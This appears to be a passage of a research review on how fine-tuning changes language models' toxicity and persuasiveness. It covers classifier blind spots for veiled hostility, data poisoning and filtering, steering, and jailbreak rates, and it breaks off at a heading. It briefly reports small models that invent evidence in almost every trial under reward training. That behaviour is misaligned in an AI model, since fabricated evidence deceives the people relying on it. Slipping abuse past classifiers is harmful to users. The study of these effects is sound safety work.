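Model A's mean toxicity score is 0.20. Model B's is (80 × 0.025 + 20 × 0.90) / 100, which is also 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, none of model A's replies count as toxic, but 20% of model B's do. If fine-tuning turned model A into model B, the mean score would not change, although one user in five would now get an abusive reply.

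Thresholds can mislead too. With a threshold of 0.5, if training raised all of model A's scores from 0.20 to 0.45, the toxic share would stay at zero, and a further rise to 0.55 would take it to 100%. Studies often use 0.5, but some use 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many do not report the threshold. Studies could avoid most of these problems by publishing the mean, the share above a stated threshold and the full distribution of scores.

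Some tests look for the worst of many replies. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, describe two common measures that use 25 replies to each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores and averages it over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one reply exceeds 0.5. If each reply independently has a probability p of being toxic,

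toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)²⁵.

If replies were independent, a model that writes a toxic reply 1% of the time would have a toxicity probability of 22%, and one that does so 4% of the time would have a toxicity probability of 64%. Real replies are not independent. If all of a model's toxic replies came from the same 4% of prompts, and every reply to those prompts was toxic, its toxicity probability would be 4%.

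A worst-of-25 figure suits a developer who worries about rare failures among millions of conversations, but it is a poor guide to an ordinary user's experience. Hawkins and colleagues instead took one reply per prompt, up to 50 tokens long, and had the model pick the most likely token at every step. That makes the test repeatable, but it cannot reveal abuse that appears only occasionally.

### False alarms and missed hostility

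Classifiers often score a text by its words and style instead of what it does to its target, which produces false alarms on some dialects. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite 2019 research that found models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested the open classifier toxic-bert and still found average toxicity scores 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English.

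Merely mentioning a minority group can also raise a score. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" was rated toxic. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024 and found the same weakness. Google's Natural Language API, a separate product from Perspective, did worst. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

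The audit also measured how often the services missed veiled hostility. One test set, ToxiGen, contains mostly machine-written statements. One of them ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in this set but wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. It missed 20.9% when the comments were longer and more openly hostile. An older version of OpenAI's classifier missed 53.4% of the hateful posts in a collection of implicit hate written by people.

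Open systems also have trouble telling a harmful use of a word from a harmless one. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, from a simple keyword list to two current multilingual models built to flag harmful text. They used pairs of hateful and harmless texts that look alike, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker.

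Much of this evidence concerns hatred of groups, so the error rates may differ for personal insults on Change My View. Errors matter less when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning if the error rate stays constant, but fine-tuning can change the model's style and, with it, the error rate.

Suppose that 20% of a model's replies are openly hostile and the classifier misses 20.9% of those, as Perspective did. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate is about 16%. Now suppose safety fine-tuning teaches the model to replace every open insult with a veiled one, and the classifier misses 75.4% of these. The measured rate drops to about 5%, although as many replies are hostile as before. The opposite error is also possible, since a model that picks up friendly swearing from Reddit could look more toxic without insulting anyone.

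The risk is greatest when a developer uses one classifier both to filter the training data and to test the result, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as circular. The filter misses veiled insults, the model can learn them from the data, and the test misses them too. A second classifier or a sample of human ratings would reduce the risk somewhat.

### Changes between versions

A Perspective score can also change because the company has retrained the classifier. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 web sentences. Perspective rated 11,676 of the prompts toxic, 46% fewer than the 21,744 it had rated toxic in 2020. They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models in a public ranking, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

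A researcher who scored a model in 2020 and its fine-tuned successor in 2023 could easily have credited the training with a drop in toxicity scores that came from a change in the classifier. This could still happen today, because OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that users may need to recalibrate anything that depends on the scores. It is safest to keep all the replies from both models and score them at the same time with the same version of the classifier.

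### Toxicity and harmful compliance

Many studies of fine-tuning and safety measure harmful compliance, which means giving help that the model should have withheld, rather than toxicity. The two differ because a model can give harmful help politely or refuse rudely. They overlap only when the user asks for abusive text, such as a humiliating message to send to a former partner.

OpenAI's classifier has separate categories for harassment and advice on illegal acts, but it also returns an overall flag that covers all thirteen categories. A study that reports this flag as toxicity would count both insults and shoplifting tips as toxic. According to OpenAI's guide, even a refusal can trigger the flag by discussing harmful content.

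Measures of harmful help can also disagree. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. One evaluator judged whether each reply complied with the request, and another, Meta's Llama Guard 3, judged whether the reply was unsafe. The two evaluators could lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuned models.

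Some of the replies scored as harmful were only malformed. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, such as "B", and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe even though they contained no harmful information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also note that safety tests have traditionally accepted refusal as the only correct answer to an unsafe request. Counting only refusals cannot show whether fine-tuning made a model ruder.

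## What happens when a model is trained on persuasive but hostile replies?

Three research groups have fine-tuned models on persuasive but hostile replies from Change My View. In the two main experiments, the models wrote hostile replies after this training. LLM judges rated a small pretrained-only model slightly more persuasive than before, and three much larger instruction-tuned models far less persuasive.

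### The training data

Wichers and colleagues wanted to test a method for training a model on data that teaches both something useful and something unwanted, so that the model learns only the useful part. They took posts and replies from a Reddit archive and, to strengthen the effect of the data, kept only replies that were both persuasive and toxic. This left about 24,000 pairs, with the post as the prompt and the reply as the target. The replies averaged 5.82 out of 10 for persuasiveness, according to Claude Sonnet, and 0.362 out of 1 for harassment, according to OpenAI's moderation classifier.

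That harassment average is lower than the word "toxic" might suggest. More than a quarter of the replies must have scored below 0.5, a common threshold for counting a text as toxic. Scores cannot go below zero, so if three quarters had scored 0.5 or more, the average would have been at least 0.375.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeats the experiment and prints one of the training pairs. The poster complains that a forum for combat footage has filled up with idiots since it became popular. The reply asks why the poster cares so much, points out that anyone can ignore such people, and suggests that many of them are children or foreigners with limited English. It also swears about Vladimir Putin and suggests that the poster sees the other users as bottom feeders. The reply contains a reasonable argument, but it wanders, and it comments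 on an example "in your edit" although the post in the prompt contains no edit. Training a model to reproduce this reply therefore trains it partly to argue, and partly to swear and mention things that aren't there.

### A small pretrained-only model

Wichers and colleagues trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen-2-7B, an Alibaba model with about seven billion weights. They put the pairs into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. They trained for one pass through the data, using LoRA of rank 16. In plain fine-tuning, each prompt was a neutral instruction to write a response, followed by the post. The researchers tested the models on posts kept out of the training data and averaged the results over five training runs.

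Riché and Warncke plot the results on a graph that can be read only approximately. They put the starting model's persuasiveness in this experiment at about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 out of 10. Plain fine-tuning on 24,000 persuasive replies raised the score, but no model on the graph reached 2 out of 10. The fine-tuning therefore closed less than 24% of the gap in persuasiveness between the starting model and its training data, and the model still argued poorly by the judge's standards.

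The model was also much less abusive than its training data. After plain fine-tuning, its harassment score was roughly 0.1, compared with 0.362 for the replies it was trained on. Before fine-tuning, the score stayed below 0.2 even when the researchers asked for a very mean and disrespectful reply with profanity. That low score is probably weak evidence of how abusive the model tends to be, since a pretrained-only model often doesn't follow instructions.

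For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on data without toxic replies. They called it the "skyline", meaning the result that a good method should come close to. This model also scored below 2 out of 10 for persuasiveness. An LLM judge that penalizes rudeness might score a hostile model too low, but the skyline's score shows that this can't be the main reason for the low scores here.

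A more likely reason is that a small model can learn the style of a forum argument without its substance. Sarcasm, confidence and length vary little between replies, whereas a good objection has to fit the particular post, so a model can lower its error considerably by learning style alone. Wichers and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Three larger instruction-tuned models

In 2026, Africa and Holmes repeated the task with three much stronger models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. They too were mainly testing ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait, and they used plain fine-tuning as their baseline. They trained each model three times, using LoRA of rank 32. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples in batches of 16, for only about 313 updates. They used the same settings as for their other tasks and didn't tune them to improve any result.

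Persuasiveness collapsed in every version of the training, including plain fine-tuning. Africa and Holmes had planned to treat it as the skill the models should keep, but left it out of their comparisons after it collapsed. They do not report the scores from before and after training, so the size of the drop is unknown.

In some versions, half of the training replies were meant to show only the wanted trait, and persuasiveness collapsed in those versions too. The hostile examples alone are therefore less likely to be the cause, although they made up the other half of the data.

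The models' replies also often stopped making sense. Africa and Holmes had the judge rate coherence separately on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means an answer is somewhat confused and rambling. They report low coherence after every version of the training on forum replies. When they used their own method with forum replies, the share of replies rated above 50 was 33% for Qwen, 17% for Gemma and 30% for OLMo. When they used the same method with data about extreme sports, the shares were 93%, 96% and 86%. They don't report these shares for plain fine-tuning on forum replies.

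Part of the collapse may be a loss of coherence rather than a loss of skill in arguing, since incoherent replies are unlikely to persuade. The models could have learned this incoherence from training replies like the one about the missing edit. The judge may also give ordinary forum writing lower scores than tidy prose. Africa and Holmes could check by having the judge rate the original human replies. If those scored badly too, the models would have imitated them well.

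Their results for harassment are more detailed:

| Model | Original model, asked to be mean | After plain fine-tuning, asked to be mean | After plain fine-tuning, not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 60.2 | 24.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 59.2 | 22.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 65 | 81.8 | 8.8 |

An LLM judge gave all scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so they are not comparable with the classifier scores of Wichers and colleagues. The last column averages scores across six kinds of system prompt (a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation). These included no system prompt and one that gave the model an unrelated persona. None of the six contained an instruction to be hostile.

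Qwen and Gemma wrote moderately hostile replies without being asked to, and OLMo did this far less. The table does not give the original models' scores without a request for hostility, so we cannot use it to calculate how much of this hostility came from the training. Instruction-tuned models are usually polite to someone who posts an opinion, so the training probably accounts for most of the 24.7 and 22.8 points.

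Fine-tuning's effect on responses to requests for abuse differed greatly between models. Gemma had largely resisted such requests, and fine-tuning raised its score by about 46 points, more than its entire score without a request. Qwen had complied from the start and hardly changed. OLMo was the most hostile of the three on request, but a developer who tested it only in ordinary conversations would have concluded that the training had barely harmed it.

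Averaging over six system prompts may also hide some of the hostility. Riché and Warncke argue that fine-tuned models often show a learned trait most strongly when the prompt resembles the training prompts, and less when it contains something unfamiliar, such as a new persona. Their evidence for this was weak on the Change My View task but stronger on others. If the pattern holds for OLMo, its score with no system prompt could be well above 8.8.

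### Why the starting model may matter

The two main experiments found different effects on persuasiveness, possibly because they started with different models. A pretrained-only model hasn't been trained to answer people, so training on forum replies can teach it to do so, and even a mediocre argument is then an improvement. A strong instruction-tuned model can already write a clear argument that addresses the post, so training it to imitate Reddit users replaces its arguments with worse ones.

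A simple formula expresses the idea. If training moves a model a fraction w of the way from its starting score to the score of its training data, then

score after training = (1 − w) × starting score + w × score of the training data.

Suppose the training replies score 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training moves each model's score halfway toward that value. A model that starts at 0.08 rises to about 0.13, while models that start at 0.32 and 0.80 fall to about 0.25 and 0.49. The same data would improve the weakest model and harm the other two, even though training works the same way for all three.

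These numbers come from Riché and Warncke's version of the experiment, except for the fraction, which is invented. They measured a persuasiveness of about 0.32 for the same pretrained-only Qwen model that had scored about 0.08 in the original study, and they think small differences in the prompts explain the gap. Their training data scored 0.17 to 0.18. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored almost 0.80 before it was trained on the forum replies. In their version, training on these replies lowered persuasiveness, as the formula predicts for a model that starts out more persuasive than its training data.

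This suggests that how well a model argues on the test prompts before this training may matter more than whether it is pretrained-only. But Riché and Warncke ran each training condition only once and tested persuasiveness on general chat prompts instead of forum posts. They also mention using instruction-tuned models, so the fall may not have happened in a pretrained-only model. And their score for the training data is far below the 5.82 out of 10 that Wichers and colleagues report, so either the data or the judges' standards were quite different.

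Work by Kowal and colleagues gives the explanation some indirect support. They warn that when a model is fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests using examples of compliance, it also learns the style and quality of those examples. If the examples are worse than the model's own replies, it may become willing to argue for anything but much less persuasive. They present this as a risk rather than a measured result, and report that their own version of the training kept replies about as good and as persuasive as before.

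In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, fine-tuned models' answers to hateful posts seemed less artificial than those of models without fine-tuning, but also less adequate and less persuasive. The paper attributes this to the answers having come to resemble ordinary turns in a conversation. Only the models trained on Reddit comments moved closer in style to the study's toxic messages, with an average distance of 25.4, compared with 29.0 for models without fine-tuning. Those comments were an ordinary sample, so a model can apparently pick up some hostility from Reddit even when nobody selects for it.

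Still, the explanation is untested. Besides their starting models, the two main experiments differ in model size, number of examples, LoRA settings and judge. Any of these could have contributed to the opposite results.

A direct test would train the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of one model, such as Qwen2-7B, on the same 24,000 pairs with the same settings. One judge would rate both models before and after training, along with the human replies in the training data. If imitation explains the results, the weaker model's score should rise towards that of the human replies, and the stronger model's should fall towards it. If the training damages models more generally, for instance by making them incoherent, both could end up scoring well below the human replies. It would help to repeat the test with several prompts, since the starting score seems to depend heavily on the wording.

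Another training run could test whether weak arguments or hostility makes the model less persuasive. Researchers would add insults to the instruction-tuned model's own best arguments and train the model on the result. If the model loses persuasiveness because forum arguments are weak, it should lose little here. If hostility is responsible, its persuasiveness score should still drop, provided that the judge can rate reasoning separately from tone.

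### Two traits in one filter

Wichers and colleagues selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic, so their main dataset doesn't isolate the effect of either trait. The small gain in persuasiveness might come from the arguments, or from learning to reply to posts at all. The hostility might come from the insults or, as the counterspeech study suggests, partly from the general tone of the forum.

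To separate the effects of persuasiveness and hostility in the training data, researchers would need four training sets of equal size: persuasive and civil, persuasive and hostile, unpersuasive and civil, and unpersuasive and hostile. In an invented example, models trained on persuasive replies score 6 for persuasiveness if the replies are civil and 4 if they are hostile, while models trained on unpersuasive replies score 3 and 1. Training on hostile replies would then lower the score by two points whether or not the replies were persuasive, and training on persuasive replies would raise it by three points whether or not they were hostile. With only the persuasive and hostile set, researchers would see a score of 4 but could not tell how much each trait had affected it.

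The comparison model trained without toxic replies fills only part of this gap. The filter may also have made the two sets of arguments unequal. If the judge that chose the persuasive replies scored rude ones lower for their tone, a rude reply would have needed a better argument than a civil one to be selected. The hostile set could then contain stronger arguments than a civil set chosen with the same cut-off, and comparing the two would understate the harm done by hostility. Researchers could avoid this by rewriting each hostile reply in civil language without changing its argument.

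None of the three groups measured whether the models' replies changed people's opinions. The small model's gain of about one point on a judge's scale may not correspond to any change in people's beliefs. The collapse in the larger models is more likely to reflect a real loss of persuasiveness, because people would also struggle to follow incoherent replies. But readers might find a blunt, untidy comment that sounds like a person more persuasive than a judge does.

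## What happens when the training data are civil, filtered or harmless?

Training on hostile forum replies made models hostile, but using better data does not reliably prevent toxic output. Several small models wrote more toxic text after training on harmless instructions, and a model trained partly on ordinary Reddit replies insulted some of the people it was meant to calm down.

### Harmless instructions

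In 2024, Hawkins and colleagues measured how often small open models from Meta, Google and Microsoft completed a sentence with toxic text. They used the random and severe openings already described, plus 400 prompts about race, age, gender and religion. They then trained each instruction-tuned model with LoRA for one pass over Dolly, a dataset of roughly 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. The table gives the share of toxic completions at each stage.

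| Model | Pretrained-only | Instruction-tuned | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' own instruction tuning had lowered toxicity in all four models where the comparison was possible. Training on Dolly then raised it in five of the six models. Gemma-2B went from about 26 toxic completions in 2,400 to about 211, more than its pretrained-only version produced. The exception was Llama 2, which had started with the highest rate and whose change was too small to distinguish from zero.

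Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training or picked up patterns from Dolly. Forgetting should move each model back towards its own pretrained-only rate, while learning from Dolly should bring them all to a similar rate. The results fit the second explanation a little better. The six models' rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before training on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it, and Gemma-2B, which had the lowest pretrained-only rate, finished with the highest. But Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2-2B both ended just below their pretrained-only rates, as expected if they had forgotten their safety training, and six models are too few to show which explanation is right.

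The test itself may also have contributed. Its prompts are mostly unfinished sentences, which an instruction-tuned model may comment on or decline to continue. If training on Dolly made the models more likely to finish the sentences, measured toxicity would rise even if the models were no ruder when answering questions. The researchers did not check this.

They also tested twelve versions of these models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online. The toxicity rate rose from 1.1% to 2.4% in a version of Gemma-2B for customer support, and from 3.5% to 10.0% in one version of Phi-3. On the severe prompts, Llama 3.1's rate fell from 7.2% to 5.7% in a version tuned for German and rose to 10.2% in one tuned for Chinese. An "uncensored" Llama 2 rose from 6.3% to 10.0%, but a version of Gemma-2-2B altered to stop refusing requests barely changed, from 0.6% to 0.8%. None of the people who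 shared these models had published safety results for them.

Newer work on harmful compliance also finds that the effect of harmless data varies by model. In *DataShield* (2026), training on Alpaca, another harmless set of instructions, caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe one in Qwen2.5. The researchers then removed the 20% of examples that seemed most likely to reduce safety. This helped, but not always enough. In one case, Llama 3 trained on the remaining Dolly examples still gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in one test, compared with 12.75% before this training.

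### Comparing models at the same level of skill

Hawkins and colleagues tested their models after a single pass through the data, citing earlier work in which the number of passes made little difference to safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained for five passes and found that the number can matter a good deal. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common. By the end, the two largest of their four models were about as safe as before training, a smaller Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average. The models were also usually best at their new task after the last pass, so a developer would probably use that version. A test after one pass may measure a model when it is least safe and has not fully learned its new task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured harmful replies rather than toxicity, so the toxicity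 that followed training on Dolly might not fade in the same way.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns the intended skill, and then compare safety. Otherwise a method can look safe because it has taught the model very little. In one example, using Llama-8B and school mathematics problems, they compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, a variant that adjusts the trained matrices after training to protect the model's safety training.

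| Version of Llama-8B | Correct answers | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, settings chosen for safety | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, settings chosen for accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The version with the fewest harmful replies had hardly improved at mathematics, so it is fairer to compare LoRA with the accurate version of SafeLoRA, which did about as well at the task and still gave less than half as many harmful replies. On science questions, however, the most accurate version of SafeLoRA gave fewer correct answers than LoRA (69.9% versus 74.1%) and more harmful replies (6.7% versus 3.6%).

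The small model that Wichers and colleagues trained on hostile replies was much less abusive than its training data, but it had also learned little about arguing. To test whether civil data are safer, researchers could train one model on civil replies and another on hostile ones until both are equally persuasive, then compare their toxicity. If they instead train both on the same number of examples, the more polite model may be more polite only because it has learned less.

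Even for a single skill, whether training appears to make a model more harmful can depend on the safety test. After the mathematics training, Llama-8B produced fewer harmful replies than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and more on another.

### Civil arguments from Change My View

Harmless instructions contain little argument. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) instead fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on political arguments, using about 1,400 posts from Reddit's Change My View, about 2,900 Twitter replies to members of the US Congress, or both. They conclude that the Reddit data produced safer but more rigid arguments and that mixing in Twitter data made the model more adversarial and toxic.

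Their average toxicity scores from Perspective do not support that ranking:

| Source of the data | Human posts | Model given examples in the prompt | Model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.210 |
| Reddit and Twitter | 0.187 | 0.073 | 0.176 |
| Twitter | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.180 |

The Reddit-trained model has the highest average toxicity of the three. The paper puts the rise from human posts to the fine-tuned model at 0.8 standard deviations, but its reported averages and spreads imply about 0.2. In a more detailed breakdown, the Twitter-trained model was worst, particularly for personal attacks and incoherence, so it is hard to say which dataset made the model most toxic.

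The table shows much more clearly that each fine-tuned model was between two and just over three times as toxic as the same model with a few examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Each also came close to the toxicity of the human posts it had learned from. The models apparently learned the posters' tone along with their arguments, and the posts were only relatively civil. Among posts that engaged with other people's views, annotators found incivility in 29% of those from Reddit and 44% of those from Twitter. Among posts that gave reasons, they found it in 22% of those from Reddit and 21% of those from Twitter.

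The claim about rigidity is based on the researchers' reading of the arguments and on rhetoric scores. A language model rated each argument from 0 to 12 on how much it agreed with or acknowledged another view and, separately, on how much it disagreed. The model's scores closely matched those of human annotators. GPT-3.5's Reddit-style arguments averaged 0.9 for disagreement without training or examples, and 7.7 after training on Reddit posts, almost the same as human posts (7.9). For agreement, the Reddit-trained model scored 1.6 and the human posts 2.1.

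Fine-tuning therefore turned a model that rarely contradicted anyone into one that argued roughly as hard as a forum user but conceded slightly less. Conceding less could make it less convincing, since Freeborn and colleagues found that concession was the strategy most strongly associated with winning a delta, but Churina and Jaidka did not measure persuasiveness. Some of the arguments were also barely coherent. One that they chose to illustrate low incivility describes geeks as a "touchy bunch" who have learned to love "the submerged submarine".

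### Answers to hate speech

Unlike the other studies, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* measured both toxicity and persuasiveness in the same fine-tuned models, with people judging the persuasiveness. The main model was an instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-13B. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so the results may not carry over to current models, which are far better at following instructions.

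The researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 pairs of hateful posts and answers to them. For some versions, they added about 7,500 ordinary comments and replies from five political forums on Reddit. Each version then answered 128 toxic comments. The original model wrote no toxic answers, while fine-tuning led to one (0.8%) without the Reddit data and 17 (13.3%) with them. One of the worst answers, from a version that was also given the user's earlier comments, was a joke about killing children before they could grow up to vote for Democrats.

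About 19% of the ordinary Reddit pairs scored above the toxicity threshold, compared with 5% of the counterspeech pairs. The model's average toxicity score rose from 0.05 to 0.12 after training on the counterspeech pairs, and to 0.18 when the researchers added the Reddit replies. When they instead added a second collection of human answers to hate speech, the average reached 0.29, although only 1.5% of that collection was toxic. The share of toxic training data therefore does not seem to fully explain the scores. One possible reason for the 0.29 average is that a reply asking someone to stop using a slur may mention the slur, and classifiers often flag the word itself.

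About 4,800 people rated answers from seven versions of the system. They rated persuasiveness by judging how likely each answer was to bring the toxic commenter back to a civil conversation, and how likely it was to do the same for the whole discussion. All four fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model. The versions that did best were not fine-tuned. Their prompts included earlier messages from the conversation and, in one case, the user's past comments.

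Something other than toxicity must have lowered the fine-tuned models' persuasiveness ratings, because the raters saw only the 20 most typical answers from each version, and none of these exceeded the toxicity threshold. The fine-tuned models' answers were much shorter, averaging about 17 tokens compared with 73, and often did not object to anything. To one toxic comment, the version trained on both datasets replied, "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful."

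The researchers counted the answers that contained no request, instruction or appeal to shared norms. The original model wrote no such answers, but they made up 83% of its answers after training on counterspeech alone and 81% after training on counterspeech and Reddit replies. The counterspeech examples mostly argue with a hateful claim without asking its author to behave differently, and the model evidently learned to do the same. The two datasets therefore harmed the model in different ways, and a filter that blocked every toxic answer would leave most of the ineffective ones in place.

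Tone may still matter among civil answers. Answers whose dominant emotion was anger were rated less persuasive than the others, although joyful answers were also rated fairly low. This is only a correlation across 140 answers, and the angry ones may have differed in other ways.

The human ratings have limits too. Raters guessed how an answer would affect somebody else, not whether it changed their own minds, and they agreed with one another hardly more than chance. With thousands of raters, the averages can still be informative because individual differences cancel out. But nobody rated the version trained only on counterspeech, so the study can't show how adding the Reddit replies changed persuasiveness. The researchers repeated the work with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, using only automatic scores. In the main experiment, rankings based on automatic scores were unrelated or even opposed to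 human rankings, so the repeat provides little evidence about persuasion.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data

If a fifth of the Reddit pairs are toxic, a developer could remove them before training. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested how much such filtering reduces toxicity. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on 40,000 conversation samples, 12,000 of which were offensive, and then gave it toxic messages to answer. It gave toxic replies 50.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% when trained only on clean data.

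With the best of three filters, the rate was 28.2%, so filtering prevented slightly more than half of the damage. Filtering with Perspective worked almost as well (29.0%), and OpenAI's moderation classifier did worse (38.0%). The toxic examples that a filter misses are enough to make the model considerably more toxic. This was a harsh test, since the researchers were simulating an attacker who poisons the data, and few ordinary datasets are 30% abuse. When the users' messages were not toxic, the models almost never gave toxic replies, even without a filter.

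Smaller amounts of bad data also have an effect. *DATE-LM* (2025) compares models trained on harmless examples with models whose training data also included a small share of unsafe ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unsafe examples raised the rate of bad replies on a test of toxic chat from 32.0% to 40.7%, as judged by GPT-4o. Filtering could lower the rate by at most 8.7 points, because it was still 32.0% when all the training examples were harmless.

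Churina and Jaidka also tried removing uncivil posts from the training data and asking the model to be polite. Asking for politeness reduced open attacks but did little to reduce sarcasm, and neither filtering nor asking reliably improved the quality of the arguments. Some of the polite replies were little more than invitations to start a conversation and share ideas.

### Can filtering the pretraining data backfire?

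Developers also filter pretraining data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automatic filters that remove sexual and other "not safe for work" material. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from certain sites or pages with explicit profanity.

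The main objection to filtering is that a model may need to have seen abuse to recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at identifying it. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), further training on selected text after pretraining made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but some prompts could still lead them to produce toxic text. The researchers wondered whether a model can ever fully forget what it learned in pretraining.

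Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should sometimes leave toxic text in the training data. They pretrained a series of OLMo models, each with about one billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an abusive anonymous forum. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data. The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts, as scored by Perspective from 0 to 100.

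| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before treatment. With every treatment, it became less toxic than the clean model, and the gap was largest with steering. To steer a model, researchers find a direction in its internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and push the activations away from it as the model generates text.

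Li and colleagues explain the result by how separately a model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

which is 0 if the direction is independent of all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. With an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along some other concept's direction, which may be one the model needs. With 0.4, the unwanted movement is only 4 units. In a toy model, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the researchers added more examples of it. They infer that a model that has read more abuse gives toxicity a cleaner direction of its own. In line with this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the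 activations of the 4chan-trained model slightly more accurately.

The 4chan-trained model's advantage is smaller when the comparison holds general ability fixed, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend. Strong steering made that model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss per token from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like choosing among 25 equally likely tokens instead of 14. With medium steering its loss was 2.85, about the same as that of the strongly steered clean model (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan-trained model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but had no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Training on preferred and rejected replies supports the argument better, because it cut toxicity substantially on both sets of prompts with almost no increase in loss.

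For SFT, adding 4chan gained only about two points on either set. The method also relies on the later treatment to keep toxicity down, but in several of the models that Hawkins and colleagues tested, harmless training on Dolly undid much of the developers' work to reduce toxicity. If something similar happened here, the model with 4chan in its pretraining data could return to a higher level of toxicity than the clean one. Li and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning their treated models again, but they did attack them with prompts designed to force harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan-trained model and 46% against the clean one, but with 200 prompts that difference could easily be due to chance.

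Filtering has a stronger record when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text related to biological weapons still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the researchers tried to train it back in. Filtering does not seem to protect as lastingly against toxicity, probably because a model needs many specific facts to give useful advice on a pathogen but only everyday words to write an insult.

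A model may not always need to have seen unwanted material to respond well to later training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, and the researchers could still align the filtered models on medical topics. This weakens the general argument for keeping bad data, though it may not apply to toxicity, which is mostly a manner of speaking rather than a body of knowledge. A direct test would repeat the 4chan experiment with much larger models and then fine-tune them on harmless data such as Dolly.

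## Does training a model to persuade work, and does it cost accuracy?

Developers can train a model to persuade by showing it examples of successful persuasion or by rewarding it for changing minds. In the largest experiments with people, training on examples had no clear effect on persuasiveness, while selecting replies with a reward model made them more persuasive and slightly less accurate. In a simulated courtroom, a stronger form of reward training led small models to invent evidence in almost every trial.

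### Three experiments in the United Kingdom

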